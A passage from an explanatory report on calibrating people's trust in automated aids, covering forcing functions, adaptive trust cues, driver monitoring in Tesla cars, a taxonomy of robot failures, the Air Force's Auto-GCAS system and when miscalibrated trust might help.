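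Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. These were the results for picking the ingredient:

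| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced checks cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The overall score hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that forced checks lowered the score on the meals it got right from roughly 72% to 67%. That drop could be chance, but it is consistent with the checks also leading some people to reject good advice. The trade-off is worthwhile where following a wrong answer does more harm than missing a right one.

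Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forced checks, so a designer might as well start with the one that takes operators the least time. At 120 recommendations an hour, 30-second waits would take up the whole hour.

Participants rated the forced checks as more complex, and they tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they used designs they liked and trusted less. *To Trust or to Think* also concludes that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers (the ingredient and its best replacement) rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. Both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient alone, so the gap may be limited to harder decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that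 too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

### Monitoring drivers

A partly automated car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver stays responsible. Driver monitoring is the nearest thing to a forced check. The car measures force on the steering wheel or tracks the driver's face and eyes with a camera. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and may finally switch the assistance off.

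In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, investigated its Autopilot system. According to the recall notice, the controls on Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers' attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed those checks could temporarily lose the use of Autosteer.

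In April 2024, NHTSA reported that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten, so an attentive driver would have had time to react. The regulator described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and considered the driver monitoring too weak for a system that people could use so freely.

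At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate, because updated cars were still crashing. It also noted that owners had to consent to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The drivers most likely to do so are probably those who trust the car too much. Investigators would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autosteer before and after the update to find out whether it failed, since continued crashes alone don't prove that.

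Monitoring also measures attention indirectly. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or face the road while thinking about something else.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

Forced checks would make matters worse for people who already reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between forecasts from a person and from a statistical algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm at work were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the person after seeing both make the same mistake.

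This differs from Guo's block-building experiment, where overall trust fell further for the human instructor, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that others cite the result as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm make a mistake. They argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. An employer introducing a new system therefore shouldn't assume that staff will reject it from the start.

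*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very limited changes. People seem to like having some control, as two of the researchers explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*.

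A limit on the size of the changes also limits the damage they can do. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts miss by ten points on average and people's own forecasts by 15. If 40% of people use the algorithm, the average error is

40% × 10 + 60% × 15 = 13 points.

Now let people change its forecasts by up to two points, and suppose that 80% then use it. Even if every change makes the forecast two points worse, the average error falls to

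80% × 12 + 20% × 15 = 12.6 points.

The benefit depends on the algorithm forecasting better than the people who use it. If its forecasts were off by 20 points, the same freedom to adjust them would lead people to rely on worse forecasts. Small adjustments also suit numerical forecasts better than yes-or-no advice. An operator whose aid has failed in fog needs to reject its answer completely, which a two-point limit would prevent.

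### Cues that follow a bad choice

Forced checks discourage reliance in everyone, and adjustable forecasts encourage it in everyone. An adaptive system would instead work out which way a particular person is erring. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, give a rule for doing so. It uses four probabilities:

- T is how likely the user thinks the system is to succeed.
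- S is how likely the user thinks they are to succeed by hand.
- A is how likely the system really is to succeed.
- M is how likely the user really is to succeed by hand.

The user over-trusts the system if T > S and M > A, meaning they believe the system is better at the task when they are better themselves. The user under-trusts it if T < S and M < A. A program cannot observe T or S, but it can observe the user's choice. Presumably T > S if the user hands over the task, and T < S if they do it by hand. The only other information the program needs is whether A or M is larger.

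An operator who is right 75% of the time alone over-trusts the aid by following it in fog, where the aid is right 60% of the time. The same operator under-trusts the aid by working by hand in clear weather, where the aid is right 90% of the time.

This rule detects a poor choice of who should do the task, which isn't quite the same as miscalibrated trust. The program would classify overconfident operators as under-trusting, even if they knew exactly how reliable the aid was.

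Okamura and Yamada tested the part of the rule about over-trust with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could leave the inspection to the drone or examine a photograph themselves. They had learned that people were right about 75% of the time. The drone was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints, then 50% of the time after a thunderstorm began. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

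The program gave a cue when a participant chose the drone in bad weather and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." A control group received no cue. The results cover the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints:

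| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Right answers, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Sentence | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without cues barely changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the dark images and the falling indicator. Every group with cues did significantly more by hand after the weather worsened, but only the group given the sentence had a significantly higher manual rate than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the sentence worked best because it referred to the choice, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

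The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. On another measure, the ability to distinguish roads with potholes from roads without them, the group that saw the sentence did significantly better than the control group. But this group was still right only 72% of the time. People working by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time, so the group would have done better by ignoring the drone.

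Some may have accepted the loss to save time. Participants had a time limit, and the designers expected an inspection to take 15 seconds by hand and 10 seconds automatically. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying M by a factor that reflects how much the user wants to do the job by hand. A factor of 0.5 reduces the 86% to 43%, which is below the drone's 50%, so using the drone no longer counts as over-trust.

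The cues also may not have recalibrated anyone's trust. Participants may simply have obeyed a sentence that advised against their choice. Going back to the drone after the storm ended would have shown that they were following its reliability, but the experiment did not test this. The analysis excluded another 78 people because they flew the drone off course and ran out of time.

### Predicting whether a cue will help

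Okamura and Yamada's program waits for bad choices before it responds. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, describe a method, Pred-RC, that predicts the choice and decides in advance whether a cue would improve it. For each task, a neural network trained on other people's choices estimates the chance that this user will hand the task to the AI, once assuming that they see a cue and once assuming that they don't. Pred-RC shows the cue if

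|r0 − p| − |r1 − p| > threshold.

Here p is the AI's chance of success, r0 is the chance that the user relies on the AI without the cue, and r1 is that chance with the cue. The left side is how much closer the cue would bring the user's reliance to p. A higher threshold means fewer cues.

In the experiment, participants saw 60 images of distorted characters and chose, for each one, whether to type the answer or leave it to an AI that was right about half the time. The cue was the AI's confidence. For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would use the AI without the cue and a 65.7% chance with it. The cue would therefore narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of use from 50.5 points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed it. The participant correctly left the image to the AI.

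One image earlier, the method had failed with the same person. It predicted about a 96% chance that the participant would rely on the AI, with or without a cue, so it showed none. But the participant had recently watched the AI fail three times in a row and did the task by hand, although the AI would have been right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which usually went with AI success, and too little to what the participant had just seen.

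When the researchers gave cues at random, people's choices got worse as the number of cues fell, but with Pred-RC, fewer cues made little difference. The comparison is somewhat weak because the random cues came from the earlier session that supplied the training data, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions. Many participants had also noticed which styles of image the AI could read, so they may not have needed many cues.

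Pred-RC's target causes trouble when the AI's chance of success is neither high nor low. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the method aims for 70% reliance. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would score 70% by always using the AI, but only

70% × 70% + 30% × 50% = 64%

by using it in 70% of cases at random. In this experiment the AI's chances were mostly close to 0% or 100%, so the problem was small. For other tasks, the program would need to compare the AI with the user, as Okamura and Yamada's rule does. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that leaving out human ability is an important limitation.

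### Arguments for and against the advice

The content of a cue can also depend on the person's trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was right and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

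The doctors' trust ratings predicted their next decisions. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

In later experiments, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer if the person's last rating was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong if the rating was above 8. Both changes reduced the error they targeted and improved decisions. In one test, 60 people answered science questions with help from a small language model, half of them with these adaptive arguments:

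| When the person and the model first disagreed | Ordinary advice | Adaptive arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Showing supporting explanations every time was less useful and made doctors' decisions worse. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations make all advice more persuasive, which can help people who reject too much good advice but does little for anyone else.

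Time to think may account for part of the effect, since a ten-second pause after the advice also reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. For people with low trust, the researchers tried a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice. This did not help, and the message was false because the AI did no extra reasoning.

High trust may be appropriate when the AI is much better than the user. Suppose each question has two answers, the AI is right 95% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, then in 100 questions the AI will be right and the person wrong about 28 times, and the reverse about four times. If counter-arguments persuade the person to keep their own answer in an extra fifth of these disagreements, they lose between five and six right answers and gain less than one. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise such cases,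 and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual trustworthiness.

Their method also requires people to rate their trust after every problem, which few employees would tolerate. The researchers tried five ways of estimating the ratings from events such as the AI's recent successes. The estimates correlated with people's actual ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51 and were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust.

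### When the system misjudges itself

Adaptive methods can do harm if their estimate of the system's reliability is wrong. Suppose a program still uses a figure of 90% for the aid's accuracy in fog, when the true figure is 60%. An operator who is right 75% of the time unaided sensibly works by hand. The program wrongly classifies this as under-trust and prompts them to use the aid. If they comply, their accuracy drops by 15 percentage points.

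Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, measured how much the estimate matters. Participants worked with two image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Both were right 80% of the time and asked for help when their confidence was low. One used an ordinary confidence score, which was often high for wrong answers. The other used a separate neural network trained to recognise the classifier's errors. These were the averages from the first round, with 50 images per session:

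| | Ordinary score | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary interventions by the person | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Errors the person let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Better self-assessment by the classifier halved the errors that got through, although its classifications were no more accurate. The same pattern appeared in a second round with different people. But there were only 16 participants in total, all engineers and scientists from the laboratory that built the system. Anyone can recognise a ship in a clear photograph, so people could help whenever the classifier requested it.

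In the first round, the program also adjusted how often it asked for help. At first, it asked when its confidence was below 50%. It lowered this limit by five percentage points each time someone refused a request and raised it by five each time someone stepped in unasked. This reduces pointless requests, but it also rewards carelessness. Someone who refused ten justified requests and never stepped in unasked would lower the limit to zero, and the program would stop asking.

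Pred-RC has a similar weakness. It omits a cue when it predicts that the cue won't change the user's choice, so a person who stubbornly over-trusts the AI may receive no warning. For a dangerous task, the program could use a stronger measure in these cases, such as requiring a second person's approval.

### Too few observations

The program may also have too little data about the user. If it compares an operator who is right 75% of the time with an aid that is right 60% of the time, using ten cases for each, the aid will appear better about one time in six by chance. With 100 cases for each, the chance falls to about 1%. Since the aid performs differently in clear weather and fog, the program needs enough cases in both. Fog may be rare, and an update may change the aid before the program has collected enough cases.

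Srinivasan and Thomason revealed the correct answer after every problem, but at work the program may not receive the answer until much later. Practice sessions with known answers could provide a first estimate of each person's accuracy. Until the program has better evidence, it could treat everyone the same and use only cues that would do little harm if wrong.

An operator's choices are also ambiguous evidence of trust. Someone who uses the aid in two of three foggy cases may trust it too much, or may be testing whether an update has improved it. A program that warns them after the second use discourages this testing, which is their only way to find out whether the aid has improved.

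### Irritation and cues that people ignore

Designers adopted selective cues partly because constant ones tire people, particularly when a robot speaks them aloud. If the program's estimate of the user is often wrong, many cues are false alarms and people stop responding to them.

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) describes an online search-and-rescue game in which participants decided, in each of ten rounds, whether to accept a robot's finds before seeing how good they were. After the third round, a robot that had been doing well began to say that it would not be able to identify targets accurately, and the number of people who accepted its work fell from 23 to 13. In another version, a robot that had been doing badly apologised and said it would improve, and the number rose from 10 to 18. Both robots then performed much as before, and within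 about two rounds people were ignoring what they said.

These results are preliminary and come from small groups, but they illustrate two risks. A cue can move trust in the wrong direction, and both of these made calibration worse at first. People who have learned to ignore a robot's false statements may also ignore a true one. Designers can look for this by recording what happened each time someone overrode a cue. If the person was usually right, the cues need correcting, and making them louder would only irritate people more.

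## Matching the remedy to the cause and to the people who can act

Trust in automation and reliance on it go wrong for different reasons, and each remedy addresses only some of them. An on-screen cue can warn an operator not to rely on an aid, but it can't reduce the operator's workload or change a rule that makes the aid compulsory. Each remedy is also available only to certain people. Only a supervisor or employer can reduce the workload or change the rule, and a trainer can teach operators where a sensor fails but usually can't replace it. An organisation should therefore find the cause, choose a remedy that addresses it, and assign it to someone with the power to carry it out.

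This argument fails if one remedy works about equally well whatever the cause, or if investigators can't identify causes reliably enough to choose between remedies.

### Correcting one part of trust at a time

The idea goes back at least to 1987, when Bonnie Muir presented a model for calibrating people's trust in decision aids, as Mehrotra and colleagues recount. The approach associated with her, selective recalibration, means finding the dimension of trust that is wrong and correcting only that one, instead of raising or lowering trust in general.

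The warehouse robot described by Lucas and colleagues shows why the dimension matters. Suppose a worker believes the robot will never hit anyone. If its designers never thought about collisions, the worker over-trusts its purpose. If they did think about collisions but wrote software that detects people unreliably, the worker is right about the purpose but over-trusts the process. If the software is sound but the robot can't stop in time, the worker over-trusts its performance.

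In each case the worker stands too close, and a general warning might be enough to move them back. Under-trust is harder to correct this way. A worker who suspects that the designers ignored safety needs evidence of what the designers intended. A good record of emergency stops may not reassure that worker, because the next situation could be one that nobody planned for.

Researchers seldom check which dimension of trust a remedy has changed. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 calibration studies and found that many trust questionnaires separate performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analyse the answers separately. Esterwood and Robert did so in one experiment and found that a robot's repair messages raised people's belief in its benevolence and integrity but generally left their belief in its ability unchanged. If people doubt a robot's ability, its developers probably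 need to offer something other than a message.

Marinaccio and colleagues (2015) instead recommend a repair strategy for each type of error the automation makes, using categories from the psychologist James Reason's classification of human error. Reason separates slips and lapses, where someone has a good plan but carries it out badly or forgets a step, from mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong, and from violations, where someone deliberately breaks a rule. A navigation aid makes something like a slip when it chooses a good route but announces a turn too late, and something like a mistake when it chooses a closed road.

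Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020) object in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* that Reason's scheme does not account for the interaction between a person and a robot. A robot can do exactly what its designers intended and still lose someone's trust because that person expected something else.

### Four kinds of failure

Tolmeijer and colleagues therefore classify failures by who acted, whether they acted as intended, and whether they should act the same way in future.

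In a design failure, the robot does what its designers intended, but they later see that it should behave differently. For example, it may need a voice command that people find hard to guess. In a system failure, a hardware or software fault stops the robot from doing what it should.

In an expectation failure, the robot behaves correctly and should continue to do so, but it surprises the user. It may do something unexpected, such as leaving during a conversation to charge its battery (a commission failure), or not do something the user expected (an omission failure). In a user failure, the person acts wrongly, either by accident, such as by standing in the robot's way, or on purpose, such as by sabotaging it.

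Each failure gets a score from 1 to 4 for probability and another for its impact on trust. Multiplying them gives a risk score, which shows which failures to deal with first:

| Failure | Probability | Impact | Risk score | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 2 | 6 | Better interaction design, explanation, apology |
| System, hardware | 1 | 3 | 3 | Repair, explanation, apology, another way to do the task |
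| System, software | 3 | 3 | 9 | Repair, explanation, apology, another way to do the task |
| Expectation, commission | 2 | 4 | 8 | Explanation, apology, better interaction design, training |
| Expectation, omission | 3 | 2 | 6 | Explanation, apology, better interaction design, training |
| User, intentional | 2 | 1 | 2 | Asking for a justification, showing emotion, involving an authority figure, better interaction design |
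| User, unintentional | 2 | 3 | 6 | Training, better interaction design |

The scores are the researchers' estimates for one robot, which spent a total of just over a year in a care home, giving out information and joining in therapy sessions. It logged 1,605 navigation problems that it couldn't solve without help, or about one every two hours. People used it about 3.5 times an hour, so it had about one such failure for every seven interactions. The researchers therefore gave software failures a probability score of 3, which stands for roughly one in ten.

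The probabilities for hardware faults and deliberate misuse also came from the logs. The other probabilities are informed guesses, and the impact scores come from a qualitative assessment that drew on interviews. One participant called the robot "stupid" because it would start talking to a wall, which helps explain the high impact score for commission failures.

Multiplying the scores hides large differences, because each step on the probability scale means a tenfold change in frequency. Software failures have the same impact as hardware failures and are about 100 times as common, but they score only three times as high. Design failures and unintentional user failures both score 6, but design failures are ten times as common and have two thirds of the impact, so they do nearly seven times as much damage overall if the impact scores are taken at face value. An organisation with a limited budget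 should multiply impact by actual frequency.

Much of the advice is the same whatever went wrong. It includes explanation and apology for every failure except the user's own, and better interaction design for every failure except the system's. The more practical remedies depend on the cause. Repair applies only to system failures, such as a broken drive belt, which training won't fix. Training suits expectation failures and unintentional user failures, where the robot is behaving correctly and the person can learn to work with it.

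For deliberate misuse, Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest involving an authority figure. They cite research in which children who abused robots in shopping malls typically continued until their parents stopped them or they got bored. But Tolmeijer and colleagues found little or no research on correcting user failures, so these remedies are mostly proposals.

One failure can also cause another. Suppose someone sends a robot to another room and it begins by turning on the spot to work out where it is. The turn is correct but surprises the user, so it is an expectation failure. The underlying problem may be a design failure, because the robot didn't explain the turn. Tolmeijer and colleagues advise dealing with the original failure first, and they show how a robot could produce the missing explanation. The robot checks whether its plan would still get it to the room without the information gained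 by turning. It wouldn't, so the robot can tell the user that it is turning because it needs to know its position to get there.

The taxonomy covers only losses of trust. A person who trusts a robot too much may not have seen it fail yet, so no row of the table applies to them. The impact score also doesn't measure whether the loss of trust was justified. If a robot gets stuck once in every seven interactions, the people who trust it less afterwards may have better calibrated trust than before.

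### First remedies and the people who can apply them

The next table also matches remedies to over-trust and to causes outside the machine. It is inferred from evidence on individual remedies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Cause | First remedy | Who can apply it | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong picture of the system | Practice with each main kind of failure, or a display of the system's next action | Trainer or developer | Operators predict the system's errors in new cases, and both over-reliance and under-reliance fall. |
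| A hidden change in reliability | A prompt notice, and a confidence figure that engineers have checked | Developer, with a supervisor limiting use meanwhile | Reliance changes soon after accuracy does. |
| Too much work | Fewer tasks or more time | Supervisor or employer | Operators miss fewer failures in busy periods, even if their stated trust stays the same. |
| A wrong view of one's own skill | Scored practice without the aid | Trainer | Operators' estimates of their own accuracy move towards their test scores. |
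| Rules or incentives | A change to the rule, target or penalty | Employer or regulator | Reliance improves in teams with the new rule but not in similar teams without it. |
| An unreliable system | Repair, or a ban in the conditions where it fails | Developer or supervisor | Tests in working conditions show fewer errors by the system, or fewer by the team. |
| A system that favours someone else's interests | A change to its priorities, or disclosure of them | Developer or employer | Tests show that it no longer favours them, or users can predict when it will. |

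The person who makes the visible error often didn't cause the problem. Parasuraman and Riley call it automation abuse when designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without enough regard for how people will perform. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. Suppose a designer adds an alarm to a plant, and a manager cuts the night shift from two people to one because of it. If the remaining operator misses a fault while the alarm is silent, a trainer may be asked to correct the operator's complacency, even though only the manager can bring back the second person.

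Developers can do the most because they can change both how much trust a system deserves and what people see of it. They can also raise trust without improving the system. Lucas and colleagues describe companies whose marketing presents a system as private or expert. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust unwarranted when it comes from a good reputation or a human-like appearance, neither of which makes a system more reliable. A developer who profits from higher trust shouldn't be the only judge of whether a remedy has worked.

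Employers choose the system, the staffing and the targets. Lucas and colleagues count the intentions of both employers and designers as part of a system's purpose. Suppose engineers build a camera system to prevent injuries, and an employer uses it to discipline slow workers. The workers have good reason to distrust it, and the engineers can't gain their trust with a clearer display. The employer could gain it by no longer using the system for discipline and letting the workers verify the change.

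Supervisors can act faster than anyone else, by moving a task to another person or suspending the system for a shift. They need developers to tell them where the system fails so that they know when to do this. Trainers can change what operators know and can do, and they may be the first to notice that many trainees make the same wrong prediction. Changing the display would then probably take less work than correcting every new trainee.

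Operators usually have the least power over the system, although they see its failures first. They can check its output and report problems, but this helps only if the employer gives them time to do so and someone acts on the reports.

Regulators can set minimum standards and order recalls. For example, Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, note that civil aircraft electronics are required to have a catastrophic fault rate of around one in a billion. Such a standard makes equipment more trustworthy before any pilot uses it. Pilots still have to learn when to doubt the equipment, and regulators depend on airlines to train them.

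### A fighter jet that takes control from its pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) shows how the groups involved can have different doubts. It is intended to save pilots who are about to fly into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high acceleration. The system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

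Development of the system began in the 1980s, and the Air Force added it to its fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on an air-safety society's website, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the lives the system could save.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) lists three reasons why this wasn't enough. The warnings came when pilots didn't need them, so pilots switched them off. Pilots who were unconscious or disoriented couldn't respond, and others could misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver. Better training might have helped with the last problem, but an unconscious pilot needed a system that could fly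 the aircraft.

Interference with pilots became a bigger worry because the collision avoidance system took control automatically. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that their trust depended above all on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. Pilots could turn the system off, so it would have saved few lives if it had often interrupted them.

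Engineers dealt with this by measuring what pilots would accept. In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They also rated their anxiety so the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the engineers found that time was a better guide. Pilots would accept a recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground.

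The designers put their aims in a strict order, which was to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. That seems odd for a collision-avoidance system, but some simple arithmetic supports it. The designers expected the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. If false alarms led 30% of pilots to switch it off, it would prevent at most

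98% × 70% = 69%.

A version that waited longer, and so prevented only 90% of crashes, would save more pilots if they all left it on.

Test pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work reliably and already knew its recovery manoeuvre from their training. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display come together as a recovery approaches, which helped them anticipate it.

The engineers had a different reason for doubt. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 of them and interviewed 12. A familiar manoeuvre could reassure a pilot, but the engineers withheld trust in a new system until test data showed that it worked. They described this as "healthy skepticism". They also felt responsible for the test pilots' lives, and took particular care over data and analysis because they didn't fly themselves.

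The engineers seem to have understood the pilots fairly well. On a ten-step scale of automation, 80% of the engineers were comfortable with level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did, and 65% of the pilots chose the same level. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, level 7 was their most common answer. But everyone surveyed was involved in developing or testing the system, so their agreement is weak evidence about ordinary squadrons.

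Managers' doubts are harder to identify because Lyons (2015) combines their answers with those of the pilots and engineers. The groups shared a concern about whether operational pilots would accept the system, and emotional ties to airmen who had died were one source of trust. The programme's history suggests that funding and the programme's priority also mattered to managers. For years the Air Force treated Auto-GCAS only as support for other tests, and by 1996 it had no money left to develop the system further, so the team sought foreign partners and Sweden joined.

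In 2003 the US defence secretary told the armed services to halve their accidents. A business case then found that crashes into the ground were as frequent as before, despite numerous warning systems, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. A $2.5 million investment followed. The business case helped secure money that clearer arrowheads would not have, but it would not have satisfied a pilot who expected the system to interfere in combat.

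By 2023, the system had been in service for about nine years, and Hobbs and Li report that it was credited with saving 13 pilots. Slides on the National Academies website describe a follow-up study that sampled about 500 F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018 and used the results to help engineers improve the system. The pilots could report what bothered them, but they needed the engineers to fix it.

The case illustrates matching well but is weak evidence that matching works, because the Air Force changed several things over many years and had no comparison fleet in which everyone received the same remedy. The lives saved show that the system worked when pilots left it on, but not that pilots' trust was well calibrated. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could help them do so by showing how close they are to the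 ground. Commanders could forbid such flying and trainers could explain the danger, but engineers would again have to deal with a false activation. According to Hobbs and Li, one pilot thought a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

### When the cause is uncertain

Matching depends on a diagnosis, which may be wrong. Suppose two causes of over-reliance are equally common, and that the right remedy corrects 60% of cases and the wrong one 10%. Giving everyone the same remedy corrects 35%. An investigator who identifies the cause correctly 70% of the time does better:

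70% × 60% + 30% × 10% = 45%.

But if one cause accounts for 80% of cases, giving everyone the remedy for it corrects 50%, and the investigator would be better off not diagnosing individuals. Giving everyone both remedies would correct at least 60%, provided they don't interfere with each other. Matching remedies to individuals is therefore most useful when the causes are mixed and the remedies are expensive, or when the wrong remedy does harm, such as when an explanation makes people trust an unreliable system.

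Causes may also be hard to separate. An operator may misunderstand a system because they have been too busy to watch it. A fault in one system can also affect trust in others. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which one inaccurate system made people trust similar but independent systems less, although operators in the process-control experiments judged each system separately. An investigator who studied only the distrusted system might find nothing wrong with it.

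One practical approach is to begin with a remedy that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, and to treat the result as evidence about the cause. If errors fall when a supervisor removes a task, workload was probably part of the cause. If they don't, the supervisor can give the task back and try something else. This suits frequent, minor errors, but where a single error could kill someone, it is safer to restrict the system first and look for the cause afterwards.

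### Few experiments test the match

Wischnewski and colleagues' survey shows why there is little evidence for matching remedies to causes. In most of the studies it covers, researchers varied how well the system worked. To test matching, they would also have to create different causes of the same error and try each remedy on each cause.

The participants were often unlike the people who use these systems at work. Among the laboratory studies, 29 recruited students and only eight recruited experts. Two of the 96 papers concerned medicine, because many medical studies aimed to raise trust regardless of the system's capability and the survey excluded them. The survey also left out purely qualitative research, such as the Auto-GCAS interviews, so it understates how much is known about real workplaces.

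The results for individual remedies were mixed. In one experiment, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. In another, teaching people how a system worked was less useful than explaining its output. Telling people about a self-driving vehicle's limits in advance raised trust in both more and less capable vehicles but reduced accidents only with the less capable ones. The results may be mixed because each remedy suits only some causes, but differences between the tasks, or chance, could also explain them.

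A few experiments come closer to a real test of matching remedies to failures. Quinn tested the prediction that apologies and denials suit different types of failure, and confirmed only half of it. In Johnson and colleagues' drone teams, the training meant for equipment failures helped with the pilot's failures instead. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe an online survey by Brooks and colleagues about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving taxi. People viewed a faulty robot less negatively if it offered help with the task or contact with a person. They tended to want both after a severe failure and only help with the task after a minor one, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

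There is better evidence for matching the remedy to whether people trust automation too much or too little than for matching it to the cause. Srinivasan and Thomason improved decisions by giving supporting arguments to people with low trust and counter-arguments to people with high trust, without finding out why their trust was low or high.

Researchers could test matching directly by making two groups over-rely on an aid equally often for different reasons. They would teach one group a wrong account of when the aid fails, and give the other a correct account but too many tasks. Half of each group would then practise with the aid's failures, and the other half would have a task removed. If matching the remedy to the cause works, practice should help the misinformed group more, and removing a task should help the overloaded group more. If practice works best for both, diagnosing the cause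 would not improve the choice of remedy in this case.

### Can miscalibrated trust be useful?

In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, Collins and Juvina (2021) question the goal of constant calibration. They argue that calibrating trust takes effort, and that a partner who has failed can't prove itself again until someone gives it another chance. They point to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two players who keep betraying each other have no reason to trust each other, yet they can break the pattern only if one of them risks cooperating.

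Their experiment used a different game. In each of 120 rounds, participants had 40 points to keep or share among three partners, who were actually computer programs. For the first 70 rounds, each partner returned three times what it received. One partner was available in every round, another in about one round in three, and the last in about one in six. When a partner was unavailable, participants got their points back. After round 70, the partners returned on average only what they had received.

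Participants then sharply cut what they sent to the partner that was always available, and briefly sent a little more to the other two. Collins and Juvina interpret the increase as an attempt to build trust with partners participants had trusted less, and therefore as useful over-trust. It brought no benefit in the experiment, because the partners' behaviour was fixed in advance. The increase was too small and brief for the main statistical analysis to detect. That analysis excluded 11 of the 44 participants because their choices looked erratic.

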